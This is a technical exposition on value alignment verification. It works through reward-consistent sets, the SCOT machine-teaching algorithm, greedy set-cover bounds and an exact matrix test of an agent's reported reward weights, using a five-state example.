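# Verifying with few test queries that an agent's policy is aligned with a human's reward

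## What a verification test has to decide

Value alignment verification means finding out, with as few questions as possible, whether another agent behaves optimally, or nearly so, by a human's standards. A reward function represents those standards by assigning a number to every situation the agent can be in. The agent may be a robot or any other system that makes decisions in sequence. How it acquired its behaviour does not matter, because verification begins after training. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) stated the problem formally in *Value Alignment Verification* and compared the test they want to build to a driving test.

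Verification is hard in much the same way as a driving test. A driving examiner has not taught the candidate, cannot inspect the candidate's mind and has less than an hour. From a handful of junctions and manoeuvres, the examiner must judge how the candidate will drive on every later road, and can err by passing a dangerous driver or failing a safe one. The examiner also relies on the unstated assumption that someone who gives way correctly at one junction does so for reasons that apply at the next. In verification, the tester (the human, or a program acting for the human) must make that assumption precise enough to use in proofs.

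### The environment and its values

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each state after a given action in a given state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "environment" for everything in this list except the reward function. This usage suits verification because the tester and agent face the same environment and may differ only in their rewards.

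An example environment has five states: Start, Fork, G, X and Y. From Start, action a leads to G and action b leads to Fork. From Fork, action c leads to X and action d leads to Y. G, X and Y are absorbing, so an agent that enters one of them stays there. The discount factor is 0.9. The tester's reward per step is 1 in G, 0.5 in X, 0.2 in Y and 0 in Start and Fork.

A policy π is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

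V_π(s) = expected sum of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s.

An agent in G collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The same sum gives 5 for X and 2 for Y. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V_π of the next state).

At Fork, c is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and d is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. At Start, a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and b is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 if the agent then takes c. So the tester's optimal policy takes a at Start and c at Fork.

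Most work in this area assumes a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w is a vector with one reward weight per feature. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The assumption is less restrictive than it seems. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, and that with one feature per state the linear form covers every possible reward on states. The five-state environment has three features, one each for being in G, X and Y, and the tester's weights (w_G, w_X, w_Y) are (1, 0.5, 0.2).

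With a linear reward, the discounted sum of rewards equals w times the discounted sum of features. The expected feature counts μ_π(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of each feature when the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on. Under the tester's optimal policy, the counts are as follows.

| State and action | Expected feature counts (G, X, Y) | Action value for the tester |
|---|---|---|
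| Start, a | (9, 0, 0) | 9 |
| Start, b | (0, 8.1, 0) | 4.05 |
| Fork, c | (0, 9, 0) | 4.5 |
| Fork, d | (0, 0, 9) | 1.8 |

The count for b is 8.1 and not 9 because the agent reaches X one step later than it would reach G. The counts are useful because they contain no reward. The tester computes them once, from the environment and the policy, and can then find the policy's action values under anyone's weights with a dot product, Q_π(s, a) = w·μ_π(s, a).

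### Alignment, and the shortest test for it

An agent with policy π′ is epsilon-aligned if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V_π′(s) ≤ ε,

where V*(s) is the best value that any policy can reach from s and the tester's reward supplies both numbers. The agent is exactly aligned if ε is zero. Since ε is in the units of the tester's reward, a tester who doubles all the weights has to double ε as well to keep the same standard.

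An agent that never acts at random can have one of four policies in the example.

| Agent's policy | Value from Start | Value from Fork | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c at Fork | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| a, then d at Fork | 9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| b, then c at Fork | 4.05 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| b, then d at Fork | 1.62 | 1.8 | 7.38 |

The phrase "from every state" means that an agent can be misaligned because of what it would do in a state it never reaches. An agent that takes a at Start but would take d at Fork never reaches Fork, so if it always begins at Start, it earns the maximum reward. It is still misaligned under the definition (for any ε below 2.7), because it would choose badly if placed at Fork. Abbeel and Ng instead judge a policy by its average value over a given distribution of starting states, so the flaw would not affect their assessment if the agent always begins at Start.

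The tester now wants the smallest set T of questions, out of all the permitted ones, that satisfies two conditions:

- every agent that is not epsilon-aligned passes T with probability at most δ_FP;
- every agent that is epsilon-aligned fails T with probability at most δ_FN.

A misaligned agent that passes is a false positive, and an aligned agent that fails is a false negative. A verification test has to limit the probability of both errors. Limiting only one is trivial, since a test that fails every agent has no false positives and a test that passes every agent has no false negatives. The probabilities come from agents that answer partly at random or from a tester who picks questions at random. Otherwise, each agent is certain to pass or certain to fail, so any tolerance below 1 allows no errors. The limits also apply to each agent separately. A low average error rate over a batch of randomly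 generated agents is a weaker result, because particular misaligned agents may still pass every time.

The number of questions the test needs depends on ε. Suppose the agent never acts at random and the tester may only ask what it does in a given state. To verify exact alignment, the tester needs two questions, one at Start and one at Fork. With ε = 3, one question at Start is enough, because both policies that take action a there fall short by less than 3 and both that take action b fall short by more.

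### What the tester may ask

Brown and colleagues say that testers and agents have explicit values when they have a reward function that can be written out, and implicit values when those values show only in what they do or prefer. Human values are mostly implicit. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They write that they can both drive, but that neither could confidently assign weights to these factors. A driver's goal is easy to describe in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a program that needs a function of states can't use that description.

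When the tester and the agent both have explicit values, the tester can ask for the agent's reward and check it by calculation. If only the tester's values are explicit, as when the agent is a trained policy with no readable reward, the tester knows the right answers but has to judge the agent by its choices. If the tester's own values are implicit, the tester first has to infer the right answers from the human's judgements.

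The permitted questions fall into five types. The right-hand column gives the answers of an agent that shares the tester's weights.

| Question about | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What are your weights for G, X and Y? | 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Rewards | What is your reward in X? | 0.5 |
| Values | What is your value at Fork? | 4.5 |
| Preferences | Start to G, or Start to Fork to X? | Start to G |
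| Actions | What do you do at Fork? | c |

An agent with weights (2, 1, 0.4) is exactly aligned, and it would double each number in the table while giving the same preference and the same action. The tester therefore cannot grade numerical answers by how close they are to the tester's own, and needs another way to decide which rewards are acceptable. Answers about actions do not depend on the reward's scale, but they carry the least information. An agent that is indifferent between two actions may happen to name the right one every time, so no finite number of sampled actions can, in general, prove exact alignment.

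A few answers can settle an agent's behaviour in many states only if its choices have a common source. The standard assumption is that the agent is rational, meaning that in every state it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function of its own, which the tester may not know. If there were a hundred more forks, each with one exit to a state like X and one to a state like Y, an agent following an arbitrary list of moves could go wrong at any of them, so the tester would have to ask about all hundred. A rational agent whose weight for X exceeds its weight for Y takes the exit to X at every fork, so the tester needs only one truthful report of the two weights. Rationality is a strong assumption, since real trained systems are rarely optimal for anything in every state.

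### The consistent reward set

Which rewards, then, are acceptable? The natural place to look is a theorem from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh restate the result in matrix form. A policy π is optimal under R exactly when, for every action a,

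(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes a in every state, and P_π is the same table when it follows π. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the state values under π. Multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state if the agent deviates to a for one step. The condition therefore means that the agent cannot gain in any state by departing from π once and then returning to it. A policy that no such departure can improve is optimal, so it is enough to test one-step departures.

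For linear rewards, Brown and Niekum write the same condition with expected feature counts. For every state s and every alternative action b,

w·(μ_π(s, π(s)) − μ_π(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each inequality of this kind is a half-space constraint, which rules out all weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every constraint form the consistent reward set of π, which Brown and Niekum call the behavioural equivalence class. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition, with features attached to state-action pairs.

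In the five-state example the tester's policy produces two constraints. At Start the difference between the counts for a and b is (9, −8.1, 0), and at Fork the difference between c and d is (0, 9, −9). So the set consists of all weights with

9w_G ≥ 8.1w_X and w_X ≥ w_Y.

The tester's own weights satisfy both, with 9 against 4.05 and 0.5 against 0.2, but so do all the others in the wedge between the two planes, which contains about 17% of the directions in which a weight vector can point. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for anyone who wants to learn the reward. It partly helps a tester, who does not care which of the acceptable rewards the agent has. Many constraints are also redundant. Brown and Niekum work through a gridworld with six cells, one of them terminal, four actions per cell and two features, one for white cells and one for grey. Comparing the best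 action with its alternatives in the five remaining cells yields at least fifteen inequalities, but at most two of them are needed to describe a region of this shape in two dimensions.

Distance between weight vectors is a poor substitute for these inequalities. The weights (1, 0.5, 0.51) differ from the tester's in one entry, by 0.31, and send the agent to Y instead of X. The weights (100, 50, 20) are far from the tester's but exactly aligned. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, changes no optimal policy in any environment, which explains the second case. The constant must be added to every state, though. Subtracting 6 from the three weights of the example while leaving Start and Fork at zero makes a at Start worth −45 and b followed by c worth −44.55. The agent then takes the detour through Fork because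 it delays the losses by one step.

A rational agent should not pass just because its reward lies in the consistent set of the tester's policy. Membership proves that the tester's policy is optimal for the agent, but the tester needs to know that any policy optimal for the agent is also optimal for the tester. For example, the all-zero reward belongs to the consistent set of every policy in every environment. Here, setting w = (0, 0, 0) makes both constraints 0 ≥ 0. An agent with this reward is indifferent to everything, so it counts as rational whatever it does, including taking b and then d for a shortfall of 7.38.

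Excluding the zero reward by hand does not fix this. With weights (0.9, 1, 0), both sides of the constraint at Start equal 8.1, so a and b tie, and an agent with these weights may go to X through Fork. The tester values that route at 4.05 rather than 9. Brown and Niekum overlook such cases when they state that any reward in the set that is not constant over all states leads to a policy with no loss for the teacher. Under their assumption that an agent splits its choices evenly between tied actions, an agent with these weights earns 6.525 on average from Start, a loss of 2.475.

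The trouble in both cases comes from ties, where the weights lie exactly on one of the planes. The tester wants the aligned reward set, which contains every reward whose optimal policies are all optimal for the tester too. In the example, replacing "at least" with "more than" in both inequalities gives exactly that set. The exact tests check strict constraints of this kind, which define regions called aligned reward polytopes. A small drawback is that a test of the agent's reward will fail an agent with zero reward that happens always to take a and c, even though its behaviour is exactly aligned.

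### Learning the reward, or measuring the return, instead

A tester can reach a verdict without learning the agent's full reward. A learner has to distinguish the weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) from (1, 0.4, 0.1), but a tester in the five-state environment can treat them as equivalent. Both weight vectors lead to a at Start and c at Fork, so a single environment may not be enough to tell them apart. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose the transition probabilities, and who watches the agent act optimally each time, can identify the reward as far as is theoretically possible in a logarithmic number of environments. Even then, the experimenter cannot rule out rescaled and shifted versions of the reward, or the zero reward. Larian and colleagues call the tester's task "machine testing" and describe it as complementary to machine teaching, in which a teacher picks the smallest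 set of examples from which a known learner will learn a target.

The other alternative is to let the agent run and add up its rewards. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to decide whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold, with a set probability of error and as few samples as possible. The tester knows the policy and the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and each sample shows where one action in one state leads. In alignment verification, the tester usually knows the environment but not the agent. Policy testing also applies the threshold to an average over starting states, so a policy can pass despite a bad choice in a state where the agent rarely starts.

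When the environment is fixed and only the reward is unknown, a policy's value is linear in the reward weights, and any mixture of two rewards from a consistent set stays in the set. These properties need not hold when the transition probabilities are unknown. Ariu and colleagues construct an example with three states and two sets of transition probabilities. The same policy is worth about 0.87 under one set and 0.13 under the other, but about −0.15 under the average of the two sets. Their algorithm has to search a region without the flat boundaries that half-space constraints provide. Those boundaries let a tester check an agent's reported weights with a short list of multiplications.

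## Teaching a reward with the fewest demonstrations

Brown and Niekum developed a way to shorten the list of half-space constraints for machine teaching. In their version, a teacher who knows the reward weights wants a learner to act well under them after seeing as few optimal actions as possible. Several verification tests reuse the method, so the gaps in its guarantees also matter to testers.

### The teaching dimension

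A teacher who knows the answer needs far fewer examples to convey it than a learner needs to find it. Suppose a learner must locate a threshold on a line, with negative labels below it and positive labels above. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of choosing the examples. With n labelled points drawn at random, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n. A learner who chooses which points to ask about can halve the uncertain interval each time, so the error shrinks as 1/2ⁿ. A teacher needs only two examples for any accuracy ε. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) describes where they go, one ε/2 below the threshold and the other ε/2 above it. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes about a hundred random examples, seven questions from the learner, or two examples from the teacher.

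Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure. A concept, in their terms, is a rule that labels every instance positive or negative, and a concept class is the set of rules the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled instances that fits c and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class C is

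TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

The definition requires every learner consistent with the labels to infer c. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as one in which the choice of the first instance identifies the concept.

Finding the shortest sequence is the same problem as minimum set cover, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Here the elements are the rival concepts, and each labelled instance covers the rivals that would have labelled it differently.

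The number of examples a teacher needs depends heavily on the rivals, the other concepts that the learner must rule out. In one class that Goldman and Kearns construct, the target labels every instance positive and each rival labels all but one instance positive. A teacher of that target has to show every instance, because each example rules out only one rival. If the all-positive concept is removed from the class, each remaining concept can be taught with one example, its negative instance. An agent that follows an arbitrary list of moves is as hard to identify as the all-positive concept. Assuming that the agent is rational helps because it removes most of the rivals.

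### Shrinking the volume of possible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) extended the idea to Markov decision processes. The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, and each teacher action it observes adds one half-space constraint on the reward weights for each alternative action in that state. The learner's remaining uncertainty is the volume of the region of weights that satisfies all the constraints so far.

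To estimate this volume, the method draws random weight vectors from a cube and measures the share that falls inside the region. It then adds the demonstration that reduces this share most, and repeats until the share is below a threshold set by the user. On four small navigation tasks with three features each, learners needed about 16 times as many randomly chosen demonstrations as selected ones to reach similar performance on two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. The selected demonstrations tended to start where a long route with low penalties per step and a short route with high ones are almost equally good, because a choice made there narrows down the relative weights most.

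In the five-state environment of the previous section, with each weight between −1 and 1, the first demonstration leaves 50% of the cube and the second leaves 17.5%. No further demonstration can reduce that, because the consistent reward set itself occupies 17.5% of the cube. A threshold of 10% is therefore never reached, while a threshold of 60% is reached after one demonstration. If that demonstration was at Fork, the learner knows nothing about G and may take the detour from Start, for a shortfall of 4.95. Brown and Niekum object more generally that a small volume does not imply a small loss, so the user would have to tune the threshold for every environment. In their experiments, they ran the method until no demonstration reduced the estimate further.

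That repair fails when two actions tie. If the teacher's weights are instead (1, 0.5, 0.5), c and d are equally good at Fork, and the optimal policy takes each half the time. A demonstration of c gives w_X ≥ w_Y, and a demonstration of d gives w_Y ≥ w_X. Together they confine the weights to the plane w_X = w_Y, which has no volume, so the estimate drops to zero and the method stops. Any first demonstration halves the cube, so the method may begin at Fork, and then it never gets to Start. The learner may then have the weights (0, 1, 1) and take the detour, again with a shortfall of 4.95. Such ties are common on grids, where going up and then right often earns the same total reward as going right and then up.

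Sampling causes a similar failure even without ties. Each constraint makes the region thinner, and with many features it soon becomes too thin for any of the random points to land in it. The estimate is then zero even though the region is not empty, and no further demonstration can lower it.

### Covering the half-spaces

The consistent reward set of the teacher's policy has a finite number of flat sides. Brown and Niekum's method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for demonstrations that reproduce each side, so it doesn't need to compute volumes. Its six steps are given here with their results in the five-state environment under the original weights (1, 0.5, 0.2).

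1. Solve for the optimal policy. It takes a at Start and c at Fork.
2. Compute the expected feature counts of every state and action from the recursion μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ × (expected μ of the next state). This is the usual calculation of a policy's value with a list of features in place of the reward.
3. Write down one half-space for each optimal action and each alternative. Scale its normal vector (the vector of coefficients) to length one, and drop duplicates and vectors of zeros. Start gives (0.74, −0.67, 0) and Fork gives (0, 0.71, −0.71). G, X and Y offer no real choice, so they give only zeros.
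4. Remove redundant half-spaces by linear programming. Both are needed here.
5. Follow the optimal policy from each possible starting state for a fixed number of steps, and record which half-spaces each trajectory produces. The trajectory from Start produces the first and the trajectory from Fork produces the second.
6. Pick the trajectory that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none remain. SCOT picks one demonstration from Start and one from Fork.

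The fourth step checks whether a half-space matters by leaving it out and computing how far the remaining ones allow it to be violated. If the environment also had a state called Hall, with one exit to G and another through an empty passage to Y, its half-space would be 9w_G − 8.1w_Y ≥ 0. A linear program that minimises the left-hand side, subject to the constraints from Start and Fork, gives a minimum of zero, because (9, 0, −8.1) is the Start vector (9, −8.1, 0) plus 0.9 times the Fork vector (0, 9, −9). Any weights that satisfy those two constraints therefore satisfy Hall's as well, so the teacher need not demonstrate anything there. The same check keeps the Fork constraint, because the weights (1, 0, 1) violate it while satisfying the other two. One pass through the list is enough if the program deletes each redundant constraint as soon as it finds it. For its later tests, *Value Alignment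 Verification* also merged vectors that were almost parallel, with a cosine distance below 0.0001.

SCOT solves only one planning problem, in its first step, whereas a direct search would have to run inverse reinforcement learning on every candidate set of demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT always terminates, but their proof assumes that the teacher can eventually demonstrate every optimal action. The published algorithm computes half-spaces for all states, but its trajectories begin only in the permitted starting states. If every episode in the five-state environment begins at Start, no trajectory passes through Fork, and the sixth step repeats forever because one half-space can never be covered. Allowing demonstrations from every state fixes this, as does listing only the half-spaces that some permitted trajectory can produce.

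### How SCOT compared with the volume method

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A learner inferred the most likely reward from the demonstrations, and they evaluated the optimal policy for that inferred reward under the true reward.

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Seconds |
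|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

The volume method stops early at every sample size. Each tenfold increase in samples added only 1.3 to 1.8 pairs, so reaching SCOT's 17 would take about five more such increases, and ties might stop the method before then. Without the step that removes redundant constraints, SCOT demonstrated many more pairs, with an action in most of the 81 cells.

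The last row of the table is for 20 pairs that Brown and Niekum drew at random from the optimal policy, an average of 17.7 after removing repeats. These reduced the loss to 0.015, so most of SCOT's advantage in loss over the volume method comes from giving more demonstrations. The table doesn't show which of these two methods chooses better demonstrations when both give the same number. It also doesn't support Brown and Niekum's remark that SCOT needs significantly fewer pairs than random sampling, since the two sets are almost the same size. The table does show that SCOT's pairs are better chosen than random ones, with errors in 0.7% of states instead of 10.1%. The error rate matters more than the loss to a tester who wants correct behaviour from every state.

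In another test on 6 by 6 grids, the teacher followed a deterministic policy, so ties could not produce conflicting demonstrations. The volume method still gave too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features, and took nearly a thousand times as long as SCOT.

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, asking about the state where the learner was least sure which action to take ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the state with the largest plausible loss came close to SCOT's sequence. SCOT is only an approximate benchmark because its greedy choices may not be optimal.

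### What the greedy choice guarantees

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. But that factor applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed: k greedy choices cover at least 63% of what the best k choices could cover. SCOT keeps choosing demonstrations until it has covered everything, so a guarantee for it has to bound the number of demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes do use the factor for a fixed number of demonstrations, measuring coverage by volume, though their inequality needs a small correction. They define the quantity to be maximised as minus the remaining volume. Because that quantity is negative, the inequality would make the greedy result better than the best possible one, but it holds if the quantity is the volume removed.

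No constant factor bounds the number of demonstrations the greedy rule picks relative to the fewest possible. For example, suppose two demonstrations together cover 30 half-spaces, 15 each, and four others cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 of the same 30 without overlap. Each of the four draws half of its half-spaces from each group of 15. The greedy rule first picks the demonstration that covers 16. Each of the first two would then add only 7, so it picks the one that covers 8, and for the same reason the 4 and then the 2. It uses four demonstrations where two would do, a ratio of 2, which exceeds the 1.58 obtained by reading the claim as a factor of 1/(1 − 1/e). Larger examples of the same pattern make the ratio arbitrarily large.

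The correct bound grows with the logarithm of m, the largest number of half-spaces that one demonstration covers. Greedy cover uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations. In a grid with four actions, one state-action pair covers at most three half-spaces, so the factor is at most 1.83. The smallest cover of SCOT's half-spaces in the experiment above therefore averaged at least 9.4 pairs. The volume method's average of 8.45 was too few to cover them, however well the pairs were chosen.

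Probably no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of demonstrations. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, study a simpler learner that copies actions without planning ahead. It scores each action in each state as w·φ(s, a), picks the action with the highest score, and keeps every weight vector w that scores each demonstrated action strictly above the alternatives. Such a learner may need few demonstrations. In one example, a game has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, and the rule is to take the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but demonstrations on two are enough to teach the rule to a learner whose features are the slot number and the diamond's value.

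Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest teaching set for this learner is NP-hard in general, by turning any set cover problem into a teaching problem. The result also applies to SCOT's task of reproducing the consistent reward set, because replacing each action with a move to an absorbing state with the same features leaves the half-spaces unchanged. Linear programming finds the necessary half-spaces efficiently, so the hard part is choosing the demonstrations that cover them. For the greedy version, Bharti and colleagues give a factor of log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. This cannot be exact, since it equals zero when there are two actions, but the sum above with m = |A| − 1 corrects it. In one family of artificial problems where they could work out the minimum by hand, the greedy version found it at all 12 sizes they tried.

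These bounds compare SCOT with the smallest set of demonstrations that reproduces the consistent reward set, but a teacher may need fewer demonstrations to ensure good behaviour. In the version with tied actions at Fork, SCOT demonstrates a at Start and both c and d at Fork, because the half-spaces require X and Y to be equal. The demonstration at Start alone would have been enough, since a learner loses nothing by choosing either action at Fork.

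A more serious gap in the other direction is that SCOT computes its half-spaces from the feature counts of the teacher's policy, but the learner does not know what the teacher would do in states where it has seen no demonstration. Suppose the five-state environment also has a state called Gate with two exits. One leads to Fork, and the other takes just as long and ends in X or Y with equal probability. The teacher goes to Fork and then to X, so the half-space at Gate is 8.1w_X ≥ 4.05w_X + 4.05w_Y, which reduces to w_X ≥ w_Y, the same constraint as at Fork. SCOT therefore treats a one-step demonstration at Gate as a substitute for one at Fork. But anyone with a preference between X and Y would go to Fork, where they can choose, so the demonstration at Gate does not show which one the teacher prefers. For example, a learner with weights (1, 0.2, 0.5) agrees with the teacher at Start and at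 Gate and then goes to Y.

Longer demonstrations close this gap when each demonstrated action has only one possible outcome. If the teacher continues from Gate through Fork to X, the learner also sees the choice at Fork. Once a trajectory shows every state that follows the first action, the learner's value for that action must equal the one SCOT computed, which implies the half-space. The 9 by 9 comparison used single pairs, which leave the gap open. Its remaining errors may come from the gap, from noise in the learner's random search for a reward, or from both.

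### From teaching to testing

*Value Alignment Verification* distinguishes a teacher, who gives examples with their answers, from a tester, who gives the examples and asks the agent for the answers. For the concepts that Goldman and Kearns study, the same examples serve both purposes. A teaching sequence for a concept c contains, for every rival concept, at least one instance that the rival labels differently. If a tester hides the labels and asks for them, an agent with a rival concept gets at least one wrong, while an agent with c gets them all right. The converse also holds, so the shortest teaching sequence and the shortest test have the same length. For example, two instances around a threshold are enough to teach it or to verify it. Goldman and Kearns noted a similarity to work by Romanik and Smith on testing geometric objects, where an object passes if it is close to the target in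 a probabilistic sense.

With rewards, using the teaching set as a test is less safe. In the five-state environment with the hundred extra forks from the previous section, SCOT still needs only two demonstrations, one at Start and one at any fork. But an agent rewarded only for reaching G, with weights (1, 0, 0), can pass a test at those two states. It takes a at Start and is indifferent at the forks. If it splits ties evenly, it passes half the time. If it always turns left, it passes whenever the exit to X is on the left at the tested fork, and it then goes to Y at every fork where the exits are reversed. Each of those choices is 2.7 worse under the tester's reward. An agent with zero reward everywhere can pass in the same way.

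The weights (1, 0, 0) also fit both demonstrations, but the teacher does not worry about them. Brown and Niekum assume that the learner will not settle on a constant reward if another one fits. This assumption does not rule out ties, but a teacher can at least hope to choose or design a learner that avoids them. A tester has no such influence, because the agent already has its reward and the test questions do not change it.

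Brown and Niekum also describe a learner that assumes the teacher chose an informative demonstration, and so favours rewards under which that demonstration would be informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, averaged over 50 random rewards, this learner improved faster on SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. The tester cannot gain this advantage either, because choosing questions well does not change what the agent will do in the states that the questions leave out.

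A teaching set does make a sound test under stricter conditions. The agent must be rational, with a reward that is linear in the features the tester uses. The tester must ask about every state along each demonstration, and the demonstrations must be long enough to close the gap at Gate. The agent must also report every action it considers optimal, so that the tester can fail it if any of them is not optimal under the tester's reward. If the tester's optimal actions are unique and have deterministic outcomes, the weights of every agent that passes strictly satisfy each necessary half-space constraint. Each redundant constraint is a sum of positive multiples of the necessary ones, so it also holds strictly, and the agent's weights lie in the aligned reward polytope.

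An ordinary action test, including the one that *Value Alignment Verification* builds from SCOT's trajectories, does not meet the last condition, because one action does not show whether another was equally good under the agent's reward. Larian and colleagues, who extend SCOT to several environments, also let the learner's constraints hold with equality. A tester who can see the agent's reward weights can detect a tie directly, because the dot product of the weights and the half-space vector is then exactly zero.

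## An exact test when the agent can report its reward

*Value Alignment Verification* gives a test that checks an agent's reported reward weights with a single matrix multiplication. The test applies to a rational agent whose reward is linear in the same features as the tester's. A pass is meant to prove exact alignment. The proof works for most testers, but it fails for some who are indifferent between two actions with different consequences.

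### The matrix test

Let OPT(R) be the set of all optimal policies under a reward R, including those that choose at random among optimal actions. The aligned reward set of the tester's reward R is then

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}.

The agent and the tester do not need to have the same set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who learns a reward to compute an optimal policy only needs one with the same optimal policies as the true reward. A tester can also accept rewards that don't meet this condition. If the tester is indifferent between X and Y, an agent that always prefers X has fewer optimal policies than the tester but is still exactly aligned.

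Comparing two sets of policies directly would be slow, so the test uses inequalities on the agent's weights w′.

1. The tester finds an optimal policy π under its own weights and computes the expected feature counts μ_π(s, a) for every state and action.
2. In each state, the tester separates the optimal actions from the rest.
3. For every optimal action a and every non-optimal action b in the same state s, the tester writes down the row μ_π(s, a) − μ_π(s, b). These rows form a matrix Δ, from which the tester can drop redundant rows by linear programming, as in SCOT.
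4. The agent reports w′, and it passes if every entry of Δw′ is strictly positive.

The weights that pass make up the aligned reward polytope. In the five-state environment, with the tester's original weights (1, 0.5, 0.2), Δ has the rows (9, −8.1, 0) for Start and (0, 9, −9) for Fork.

| Agent's weights | Δw′ | Result | What the agent may do | Largest cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 4.95, 2.7 | pass | a; c at Fork | 0 |
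| (1, 1.05, 0) | 0.495, 9.45 | pass | a; c at Fork | 0 |
| (1, 1.2, 0) | −0.72, 10.8 | fail | b; c at Fork | 4.95 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.51) | 4.95, −0.09 | fail | a; d at Fork | 2.7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 9, 0 | fail | a; c or d at Fork | 2.7 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 0, 9 | fail | a or b; c at Fork | 4.95 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | fail | anything | 7.38 |

The agent with weights (1, 1.05, 0) prefers X to G, the opposite of the tester's preference. It passes because X is one step further away. Going to G is worth 9 to this agent and going to X is worth 8.1 × 1.05 = 8.505, so it goes to G. If its weight for X were 1.2, going to X would be worth 9.72. The agent would then take b, and the tester would get 4.05 from Start instead of 9.

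A pass therefore applies only to the tested environment. In a different environment where the first agent could reach either G or X in a single step, it would choose X, and the tester would lose 4.5.

### Why the inequalities are strict

The last three agents in the table are indifferent between a right and a wrong action, so a test that allowed entries equal to zero would pass them.

The strict inequality excludes only the boundary of the region. The tester's own weights give a positive entry in every row, because each row compares an optimal action with a worse one. Adding a small multiple of the tester's weights to any weights on the boundary therefore makes every entry positive. For example, adding a hundredth of (1, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.9, 1, 0) gives (0.91, 1.005, 0.002), which passes.

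*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) proves a similar result for rewards that depend on both state and action. If a policy is optimal under some reward, adding a small bonus ε to the reward for every action the policy takes makes that policy the only optimal one. The bonus raises the value of every state by ε/(1 − γ), and every other action is then worth at least ε less than the policy's action.

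A reward that depends only on states cannot always separate a policy from other policies in this way. For example, if two doors in a room lead to the same place, no such reward can make one door better than the other. Δ therefore compares optimal actions only with non-optimal ones. A row comparing the door that π uses with the other door would be all zeros, and even an agent with the tester's own weights would fail the test.

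Real agents can easily lie on the boundary, even though it has no volume. A designer who gives a feature no weight, or gives two features the same weight, may produce the kind of tie that the test excludes. For example, the agent with weights (1, 0, 0) has no reward for X or Y.

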